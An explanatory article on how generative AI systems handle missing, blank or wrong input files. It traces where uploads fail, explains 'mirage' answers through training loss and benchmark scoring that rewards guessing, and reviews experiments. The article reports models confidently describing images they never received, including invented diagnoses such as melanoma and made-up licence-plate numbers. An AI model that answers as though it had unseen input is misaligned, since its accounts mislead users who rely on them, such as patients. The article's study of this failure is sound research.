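# Whether generative AI systems verify that their input was received before answering

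## What it means for an AI system to receive its input

A generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that produces new text, images or sound in response to material from a person or another program. This material is the system's *input*. Early versions accepted only typed text, but current ones also accept photographs, recordings, PDF files and tool results. A tool result is what another program, such as a web search or a file reader, returns when the system calls it. The component that writes the answer is the *model*. A *vision-language model* takes in both images and text and writes text.

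The input to an AI system is sometimes missing, empty or incomplete. A person may forget to attach a photograph, a recording may be silent, or a long file may be cut off halfway. Models often answer anyway, fluently and without warning, as though they had the material. Whether a system confirms that it has readable input before responding depends partly on the model and partly on the software that delivers the input.

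### The path of one request

Suppose a user attaches an image to a chat and types "What does this X-ray show?" The user sees one message, but the software handles the image and the question as two objects. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide for programmers who send images to Claude, puts them in separate blocks of the request, and Google's *Image understanding* does the same for Gemini. If the image block is missing, the request is still well-formed and contains an ordinary text question.

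An AI system has received a file when the file is part of the model's *context*, the sequence of text and encoded media that the model processes when it writes an answer. The file has to get through several steps to become part of the context.

First, the browser or phone sends the file to the provider's server. This can fail because the connection drops, the file exceeds a size limit, or the user never selected it. When programmers call a model from their own software, an image can also be missing after a successful upload. With Anthropic's file service, for example, a program uploads a file once, receives an identifier, and must then refer to that identifier in a message. If the program omits the reference, the message contains no image. If the identifier matches no file, the service returns a "file not found" error to the calling program rather than the model, and a carelessly written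 program might then send the question without the image. In all these cases, the context contains the question "What does this X-ray show?" without the X-ray.

Next, software decodes the file, turning compressed bytes into a grid of pixels. Claude accepts only JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP images. Hospitals mostly keep X-rays in another format, DICOM, so somebody has to convert the file. DICOM images usually hold many more shades of grey than a JPEG can, and a bad conversion can turn nearly all of those shades black, producing a valid JPEG of the right size with nothing visible on it. A file that lost bytes in transit may still open, depending on the decoder, with flat grey where the lower rows should be. If the user sends an animation showing several views, Anthropic's software uses only the first frame. In each of these cases the context contains an image, but some or all of what the user meant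 to send is missing from it.

Encoding turns the pixels into tokens, the units that the model can process. Claude's software cuts the picture into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and makes one token from each, so an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. An X-ray of 2000 by 1500 pixels uses 72 × 54 = 3,888 tokens. For models before Claude 4.7, the software first shrinks that picture to 1269 by 952 pixels, which leaves 1,564 tokens and about 40% of the original pixels. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, at the "low" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra, shrinks pictures to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. A large mass in the lung would probably still be visible at that size, but a hairline fracture might not be. Claude's formula depends only on width and height, so a wholly black picture uses as many tokens as a good X-ray of the same size, and a program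 cannot detect a blank picture by counting tokens.

Software can also substitute one image for another at this stage. Programs that run a model for many users save work by storing what they have computed for each image and looking it up by a hash, a short code derived from the image. In versions from 0.7.0 until 0.9.0, one such program, vLLM, mistakenly computed the hash from the raw pixel values without the image's dimensions. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46722*, an image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 with the same sequence of pixel bytes could therefore share a hash, and the software could fetch the stored data for the wrong image. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) dates the notice to May 28, 2025. Two real X-rays will hardly ever have identical pixel sequences, so the fault shows only that such swaps are possible. Users selecting the wrong file is surely a more common cause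 of mix-ups.

Finally, the software assembles the context from the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, the encoded file and the question. Long inputs lose parts at this step. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* says that Claude processes only the text of PDFs of 101 to 1000 pages. If the X-ray were in a patient's 300-page PDF record, the context would hold the record's words but not the X-ray. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, would drop the picture from a Word file of any length, because it processes embedded images only in PDFs, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The same article says that only the first 110,000 tokens of a longer document go straight into the context. The rest goes to a search index, so a finding on the last page reaches the model only if a search retrieves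 it.

Software can also cut an input short and leave a sign that it did so. Anthropic's managed agents are models that work through a task by calling tools. When a tool returns more than 100,000 tokens to one of these agents, the software saves the output to a file and gives the model a truncated preview and the file's path.

A worse failure is possible in conversations with a history, because Claude has access to every image from earlier turns. If a user discussed one X-ray an hour ago and the upload of a second one fails, the phrase "this X-ray" could still refer to the first one.

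### What the model can and cannot tell

The model writes its answer from the context, using what it learned in training. The upload's progress bar, its thumbnail and the server's error log are not in the context unless software adds them. A failed upload may therefore leave the same context as a question sent without a file. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, withheld an input by deleting it from both the message and the list of inputs in the instructions. On two of the study's datasets, the plain question-answering prompts then contained no sign that anything was missing.

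The model has the whole context to work from, so it can detect that there is no image, but it cannot determine why. Whether the upload failed or the user forgot the file, the useful reply is to say that no image has come through and ask the user to send it.

Other faults leave less evidence in the image. A black rectangle could be a failed conversion or a photograph of a dark room. A sharp X-ray of the wrong patient may contain no trace of the mistake. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes an image's metadata to the model, and OpenAI says its models do not process the original file name either, so they cannot use a patient's name in the file name to detect the error.

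"Did the system get the file?" combines three questions. *Receipt* means that the whole input has reached the model's context, and it fails when the X-ray's block is dropped from the request. *Intelligibility* means that the model can make out the content of what reached it. An X-ray that arrives complete but nearly black is received but not intelligible. *Relevance* means that the input is the one the question is about. A legible X-ray of the wrong person's chest meets the first two conditions but is not relevant.

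An input is *invalid* if it is missing, blank, corrupted, truncated or the wrong one. Missing and truncated inputs fail the test of receipt, blank and corrupted ones fail intelligibility, and wrong ones fail relevance. This sorting is a little rough. If a good X-ray turned black in transit, then strictly speaking the original never arrived, but the model receives the same black image as if the user had sent one. Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing the next. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* warns that attaching or previewing a file can succeed even when transcription is unavailable, so a user may see the recording in the chat window but get no transcript.

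### Input hallucination, other errors and abstention

An *input hallucination* is an answer that treats absent content, or an absent tool, as if someone had supplied it. For example, a model hallucinates an input when it reports "a small opacity in the left lower lobe" with no image in its context. By contrast, a model that has a good X-ray but places a fracture on the sixth rib instead of the seventh has made an error about a real input. A model that dates Röntgen's discovery of X-rays to 1905 instead of 1895 has made a factual error that doesn't involve a file. These errors call for different remedies. A sharper image may help with the rib and a reference book with the date, but neither helps a model that describes an image it does not have.

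*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term *mirage* for an answer that describes visual features when there is no image, without expressing uncertainty, acknowledging an assumption or marking the scenario as hypothetical. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model fills in ungrounded details within a valid setting, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage the setting itself is false, because the rest of the conversation rests on an image that nobody sent. The answer "I see no image, but such scans are most often normal" is therefore not a mirage. A mirage can also be correct. If the missing X-ray was normal and the model described clear lungs, the answer would match the patient's condition but would not be based on the patient's X-ray.

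The opposite behaviour is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or asking for the missing input instead of guessing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models combine several views of one scene, counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly states that it cannot answer without the missing visual information. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) sorts replies to questions without their images into substantive answers, explicit declines that acknowledge the missing image, and empty replies. Separating out empty replies is sensible because a blank response doesn't show the user that the file is the problem. A model that asks for an X-ray already in its context commits a *false abstention*. A system that did this often would be useless, even if it looked safe in tests with the images removed.

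### How people confirm that a message has arrived

People face the same problem whenever they talk, and they have routines for it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, described how speakers and listeners establish that something said has also been understood. They call the process grounding, a word that writers on AI mostly use for tying an answer to its sources. On their account, uttering a question is only half of asking it. In a *presentation phase* A puts an utterance to B, and in an *acceptance phase* B gives evidence of having understood it. Meanwhile B may be in any of four states:

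- State 0: B did not notice that A said anything.
- State 1: B noticed that A said something, but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: B heard it correctly, but did not understand what A meant.
- State 3: B understood what A meant.

In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms. Barbara had apparently understood the first part of the question (state 3) but only heard the last phrase (state 2), so she checked that phrase before answering. A user would want a model that received only half an X-ray to do roughly the same, and ask about the missing half before answering.

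How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan define the grounding criterion as the mutual belief that the partners have understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People need little evidence when gossiping and more when exchanging telephone numbers. In the British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back over 70% of the time. People also check relevance. When asked about "this flower", one speaker holding a photograph of a flower patch pointed and said "You mean this one?" before answering.

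Clark and Brennan list three common forms of positive evidence: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a relevant next turn, such as a fitting answer to a question. A chat system offers poor versions of all three. The thumbnail of an attached file resembles an acknowledgement, but it comes from the interface and shows at most that the interface has the file. The user also cannot see whether the model is attending to the picture.

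Between people, a relevant next turn (a reply that fits what was said) is good evidence of receipt, because someone who missed the question can rarely produce one. A generative model can produce a fitting answer about an X-ray with no X-ray in its context, so its answer is much weaker evidence. Reading back what arrived has the same weakness unless the user compares it with the original. A caller can easily check five digits, but a patient who cannot read X-rays cannot check a description of one.

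Email comes closer to the chat case. Clark and Brennan noted that a message may never reach its addressee and that the sender may or may not learn of it. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don, who has emailed Michael about meeting at a restaurant and may telephone if no reply comes. Silence would warn Don that something may be wrong, but the user whose X-ray got lost will usually receive a prompt, well-written reply and so has no reason to check whether the image arrived.

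### Where a check can sit

Developers can have either the model or the surrounding software confirm that the input arrived. They can train or instruct the model to look for the input before answering. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes such an instruction for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, which says that a prompt may imply an image the user forgot to upload, so "Claude has to check for itself." Under the same instructions, Claude should ask first only when it can't answer a request without the missing information, such as a missing attachment. Simon Willison quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic on an earlier line that the company added to stop Claude from "thinking it can open URLs", since a pasted link adds only the address to the context, not the page's content. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to programs that call the model directly, so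 a hospital's own software would have to supply its own instructions.

The surrounding software has information that the model lacks, including error codes, file sizes and page counts, and it can stop a request before the model starts to answer. It is well placed to check whether an input arrived and to detect some blank inputs. Checking whether a picture is relevant to the question is harder for it, because that requires interpreting both, and in most chat systems only the model and the user can do so.

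## Why a generative model has an answer even when the input is missing

A conventional program that tries to open a missing file gets an error, and it stops unless the programmer has told it what to do next. A generative model has no such step. It takes whatever is in its context, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

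p(answer | question, input) = p(t₁ | question, input) × p(t₂ | question, input, t₁) × ...

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible replies given its input. If a user asks "What does this X-ray show?" and the X-ray is missing, the probabilities of all possible replies still add up to 1. Some of that total goes to "The lungs are clear", some to "There is a small opacity in the left lower lobe" and some to "I don't see an image". The last reply is a string of tokens like the others, and it is likely only if training made it likely in similar contexts.

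How likely a model is to describe a missing image, rather than say "I don't see an image", depends on its training. Kalai and Vempala point out that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a falsehood, but this explains little here, since the same model also gives some probability to "I don't see an image".

### The cost of ignoring an image

Developers train a vision-language model on examples that each contain an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. The penalty for each example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0 bits if p is 1, 1 bit if p is one half and 2 bits if p is one quarter. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

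In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues ask how much a model loses on this measure if it never uses the images. Their Proposition 1 compares the best possible model with the best possible model whose answers do not depend on the image. The proof rests on a standard fact. If the correct answers in some situation follow a distribution p and the model predicts r, the average penalty is

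H(p) + KL(p ‖ r).

H(p) is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that no model can avoid. KL(p ‖ r), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far r is from p, and it is zero only when the two match. The best a model can do is therefore to match the true frequencies. A model that uses the image can match them for every pair of question and image, and its average penalty is H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image can only match them for every question, and its average penalty is H(A | Q). The difference is

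H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

I(A; V | Q) is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose every question is a yes/no question, the image always settles the answer, and 80% of the correct answers are "yes". A model that reads the images perfectly has a penalty of zero. The best model that doesn't use them gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 every time. Its penalty is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits when the answer is "yes" and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.322 bits when it is "no". The average is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.72 bits. If 95% of the answers are "yes", the same calculation gives 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits. With an even split, the average penalty is 1 bit, the maximum for this model on yes/no questions.

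Training makes the model in this example good at guessing by pushing it towards accurate probabilities rather than full confidence in "yes". If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 when only 80% of the answers were "yes", its average penalty would be 1.34 bits.

Ignoring the image adds 0.72 bits of loss out of a possible 1, which is substantial. Ahmed and colleagues call a model a "mirage solution" if it ignores the image and its loss is within some tolerance ε of the minimum, so whether such a solution exists depends on the questions and the choice of ε. The added loss is less visible in longer answers. If only one token in a 20-token answer depends on the image, 0.72 bits averages to 0.036 bits per token, though training can pick up gains that small too.

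The benefit of seeing the image varies widely between question sets. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions from ten collections, with and without the images. Images raised the models' average accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and 75 points on TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs), but by only 3 points on MicroVQA (multiple-choice questions about microscope images) and about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). They warn that these gains do not estimate I(A; V | Q), because a small gain can mean either that the image adds little or that the models failed to use it. On MMMU-Pro, the models averaged only 10% correct with the images and 6% without, so the gain there is a poor measure of how informative the images are.

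Ignoring the image therefore greatly hurts a model's performance on scanned documents, and Proposition 1 gives no reason to expect a model to do it. This behavior is a more plausible concern for specialist multiple-choice questions, where a model trained on a lot of text can often work out the answer from the wording.

The proposition shows that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, but Ahmed and colleagues note after the proof that it does not show that training selects one. They hypothesize that training might do so because developers usually start with a language model already trained on a lot of text. The text alone then predicts many answers well from the start of joint training, which leaves less error for the visual part to learn from, an effect known as gradient starvation.

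A model that ignores its images, including whether there are any, cannot notice that one is missing, but a model that reads images well may also fail to notice. On DocVQA, the five models averaged 89% correct with the page in front of them, so they were plainly reading it. Without the page, they still gave substantive answers to 39% of the questions. Proposition 1 cannot explain those answers because it covers only examples in which the image is present.

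### What training leaves open

In Proposition 2, which covers the missing image, Ahmed and colleagues assume that every training example contains an image that the question is about. The loss is an average over those examples, so it doesn't depend on the probabilities the model would give without an image. Two models that behave identically on the training set would have the same loss, even if one would ask for a missing X-ray and the other would describe a tumour. Besides failures of receipt, the argument covers failures of intelligibility, such as a black rectangle, and of relevance, such as the wrong patient's X-ray, because neither is an image that the question is about.

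The model still has to assign probabilities in these untrained cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that the question makes likely:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q), summed over images v.

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability that the model has learned from its training data to assign to image v when the question is q. (The paper writes the sum as an integral.) For example, 70% of the X-rays that usually come with the question "Is there a fracture?" might show a fracture. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when there is a fracture and 0.1 when there isn't, then without any X-ray it answers "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "no" with probability 0.34.

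The model has learned never to reply "There is no image" to a real X-ray, so the probability of that reply is close to zero for every v in the sum, and so is the average. If the model does average in this way, it will hardly ever report a missing image, however well it reads real ones.

The averaging would also explain why invented descriptions are coherent. Drawing a reply from this average amounts to picking one image at random, weighted by how likely each image is, and then answering about it. Each reply would read like a description of a particular X-ray, and asking again might produce a description of a different one. If one kind of image is far more likely than the rest, nearly all the replies would describe that kind.

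The images a model treats as likely may not be typical of patients. People tend to keep, publish and ask about scans with noteworthy findings, so Ahmed and colleagues expect the imagined images to lean towards such findings. Results from Asadi and colleagues fit this expectation. They asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a description and diagnosis of each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying an image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases taken together were more common.

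That result doesn't establish the averaging. A model could produce the same skew by having learned which diagnoses tend to follow such questions in medical writing, without forming anything like an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the internal activity of vision-language models, lists three possible sources for answers of this kind: expectations from the text, regularities in the dataset, and internal visual assumptions that no image supports. Only the last corresponds to an imagined picture. The averaging is only a supposition in Proposition 2, and the proposition's first part, that the loss leaves the case open, holds without it.

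Asadi and colleagues removed the images from a set of questions and gave the questions to GPT-5.1 in two ways. In one version they didn't mention the removal, and in the other they told the model that there was no image and that it should guess. It scored worse when told to guess. If the model had given the most likely answer to the question in both cases, the scores should have been about equal, so the researchers suspect that the model uses a different mechanism when it behaves as though it had an image. This is possible, but the added instruction also changes the context and may just make the model more cautious, so the comparison doesn't show that anything like an image is involved.

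### How realistic the missing-case assumption is

The weakest premise of Proposition 2 is that training never includes a missing image. This may hold for a research dataset that pairs every question with its picture, but it is less plausible for a commercial assistant. When an upload fails completely, the model receives only text, and the enormous amount of text it was trained on presumably includes people replying that an attachment didn't come through. Developers can also add such cases on purpose.

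The five models tested by Ahmed and colleagues had evidently learned to report a missing image in some cases. Without the images, they explicitly declined 43% of the DocVQA questions and 49% of the TextVQA questions. They declined almost none of the MicroVQA questions, answering 86% and giving empty replies to the rest. The likelihood that a model will report a missing image therefore depends heavily on the question.

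The models declined most where the image mattered most, which could support Proposition 1, but the format of the question seems to matter more than the amount of information in the image. Over the averages for the ten collections, the accuracy gained from the image correlated strongly with the rate of answering without it, at −0.87. However, the collections also differ in the form of their questions, and the correlation was only −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones. (It was −0.48 for yes/no questions, which came from only two collections.) Models may be more likely to answer when given a list of options, one of which must be right, than when asked an open-ended question such as "What is the invoice number?"

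Retraining provides a more direct check on Proposition 2. When Ahmed and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only on questions with their correct images, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The test used 1,500 invalid inputs, split equally among black images, wrong images from the same field and wrong images from another field. More training on valid inputs therefore did not teach the model to handle invalid ones, and the model stopped declining most of the inputs it had declined before. This may be partly a matter of style, because the correct answers in the training set had a median length of three tokens. The model was also learning to be terse, and a three-token answer has little room for a warning.

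### Why it pays to guess

Missing training cases explain why a model might not have learned to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers' methods may also teach it not to decline. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing may raise a model's score and never lowers it.

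If a model picks at random on a four-option multiple-choice question about an image that never arrived, it scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 points on average. If it asks for the image, it scores 0. Under this scoring, however unsure the model is, giving an answer that has any chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1.

Now suppose that each error costs one point. The random guess earns 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5, and abstaining, at 0, is better. More generally, let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct and L the penalty for an error. Answering earns

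p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is more than 0 only if p > L / (1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident can set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) For a random choice among four options, the break-even penalty is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third of a point, so even a fairly mild penalty would make blind guessing on such questions lose points on average.

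Testers can give partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the two are equivalent. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The researchers also want each question to state how it will be marked, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

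Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. This affects how models rank on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

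This argument needs adjusting before it applies to missing inputs. SimpleQA asks about facts that a model may or may not know, whereas a typical image benchmark supplies every picture. A model that asks for missing pictures therefore gains no points for this skill, but it can lose points by wrongly treating a picture as missing. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, then learns to watch for missing images but wrongly declines 2% of valid questions. If these errors are spread evenly over the questions, its score drops to 0.98 × 80% = 78.4%. If a fault in the testing software does drop the images, a model that guesses scores points that the careful one misses.

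According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, evaluations set the wrong incentives, though they do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers use scores to choose between model versions and training methods, and they are less likely to adopt a method that lowers the headline score.

Reinforcement fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for each, can make a model less likely to say that it can't answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured how often four models refused questions that have no solution, before and after this stage, and reports a significant drop in refusals for all of them. These were text problems, not requests with missing files, but both call for the model to say that it can't answer.

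Test-like instructions have a similar effect when the input is an image. Without added instructions, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested produced mirages for more than 60% of questions whose images had been removed. Instructions common in benchmark testing raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate on the 1,500 invalid inputs from 44.7% to 89.9%. The models may have learned to guess in exams, or they may simply have been following the instructions, since a model told to give only the answer can't comment on the image without disobeying. Either way, a developer who adds such an instruction to get tidy output makes missing images harder to notice.

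### Why the failure is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some hallucination is unavoidable in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. This does not show that invented images are unavoidable too. The proof relates writing a valid statement to the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or not, and shows that the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of classification errors. A model cannot classify facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

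"Don't describe an image when there isn't one" is a simple rule. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, it belongs with spelling, which models learn almost perfectly from enough examples, and not with birthdays. Their lower bound therefore gives no reason to think that a model must invent missing images. Distribution shift, another cause they mention, fits better. It means that the prompts in use differ from those in training. A dark or damaged X-ray is a harder case.

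Kalai and colleagues also stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would not be very useful as an assistant, but it shows that a system can always abstain.

Later training can supply the cases that Proposition 2 finds missing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* describes a reward that does so. On an answerable problem the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. On an unanswerable one it earns 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else. Let u be the probability, given the context, that the input is missing, and let p be the probability of a correct answer if it isn't. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing is better when

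u > p / (1 + p).

For a model that answers 80% of valid questions correctly, this means refusing when the input is more than 44% likely to be missing. With no image in the context, u should be close to 1, so refusing is clearly better. If the training set contains no missing inputs, u is always 0 and refusing is never the better choice, which is the situation Proposition 2 describes.

Other researchers have rewarded more than refusal alone. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to refuse and then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. The first stage of training used about as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so that the model would not favour either response. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards models that write out their reasoning for both accuracy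 and efficiency, with efficiency based on the point at which the model first identifies that something is missing. The aim is for the model to stop there instead of going on to invent an answer. Ahmed and colleagues add blank and wrong images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response, which sharply lowers the mirage rate.

Such training can also be narrower than the developer intended. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to refuse when told that it could, but not to recognise unanswerable questions on its own. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the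 system prompt.

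## Experiments that remove or replace the image

The most direct test of whether a model notices a missing image is to ask about an image without sending one. Asadi and colleagues did this in March 2026 with a question set called Phantom-0.

### Questions sent without their images

Phantom-0 has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text through the developers' programming interfaces, with no system prompt and no hint that an image was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image."

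GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of all questions in a category for which GPT-5 found neither. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged mirage rates above 60% across the categories. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a teaching outline based on the paper, gives rates of 90.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

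This measure is a little loose. It counts a general answer that describes no picture as a mirage if the answer has no caveat, but it does not count "this is probably a plaque", which describes a lesion in a photograph that was never sent. Asadi and colleagues also do not report comparing GPT-5's verdicts with human ones. But the replies they print are blatant enough that a stricter judge would probably not change the results much. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini-3-Pro Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon. Gemini-3-Pro also gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

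A mild instruction raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% in most models. It told the model to be a helpful assistant and to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Testers use such wording because it improves answers when the image is there. Without the image, it raised the mirage rate in all but one of the models that reason at length before answering, though one might expect it to make a model look for the evidence and find none.

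### Invented diagnoses

Gemini-3-Pro received 200 requests each about a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. It diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result. Its most common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Each of these requests began with "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the notes that software adds when a user attaches a file, and each asked for a final diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows what Gemini-3-Pro invents when its context falsely states that an image is present, but not how often the model would notice a missing scan without that statement.

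The tendency to report disease also seems to depend on how the user asks. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several models with yes/no questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, without giving them the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "yes" only 1.6% of the time, MedGemma-1.5-4B 8.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B 30.5%. The comparison with Gemini-3-Pro is rough because these are different models. Still, a patient may get a false alarm when asking for a diagnosis but a false all-clear when asking "Is there a fracture?" In response to a Phantom-0 question, GPT-5 also reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that did not exist.

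### Correct answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues' second finding concerns accuracy. They ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames, and defined the *mirage score* as

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

On average, each model kept 70–80% of its accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

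The mirage score measures how well models answer without the image, not how often they produce mirages. If a model replies "I can't see an image, but B is the most likely answer" and B is correct, the reply raises the score although it is not a mirage. A model that invents a licence plate number does produce a mirage, but it has practically no chance of being right, so its answer is unlikely to raise the score. The instructions for most of these benchmarks also told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model could not ask for the image without disobeying. A high mirage score is therefore evidence that a benchmark result does not prove a model used the images, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would notice a missing one.

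Random guessing accounts for part of the mirage score. A guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that gets 60% with images would have a mirage score of 33% from guessing alone. On yes/no questions, a model that gets 80% with images would have a mirage score of 62.5% from guessing.

Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile with its headline claim. In a later step, Asadi and colleagues count the questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. Gemini-3-Pro got 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions right, or 32%, against 68.8% with images, which gives a mirage score of 47%. On MedXpertQA-MM it got 758 of 2,000, for a mirage score of 49%. In both cases the images added more than the text alone supplied, although the paper states that the reverse held for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from separate runs, but the paper does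 not say so. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the same calculation gives scores between 63% and 75% on three benchmarks, which is closer to the claim.

To test how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On unseen questions from the same set, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned which answers tend to go with which wordings in ReXVQA, not how to diagnose patients without scans, and the radiologists presumably had no comparable practice.

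Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make comparisons between models fairer. It removes every question that at least one of the models answers correctly without the image. With three models, B-Clean left about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark (240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro). The ranking of the models changed on the last two.

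The filter removes many sound questions along with the bad ones. If three models each picked one of five options at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them all even if their wording contained no clues to the answer. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images in place, which is below the 20% expected from random choice. This could happen if GPT-5.1 partly relies on the text, because the filter kept only questions on which its text-based guess was wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability.

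### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without their images, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with such an instruction than when the image was removed without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the instruction in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. Ignoring the ties, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries, so the drop is probably real.

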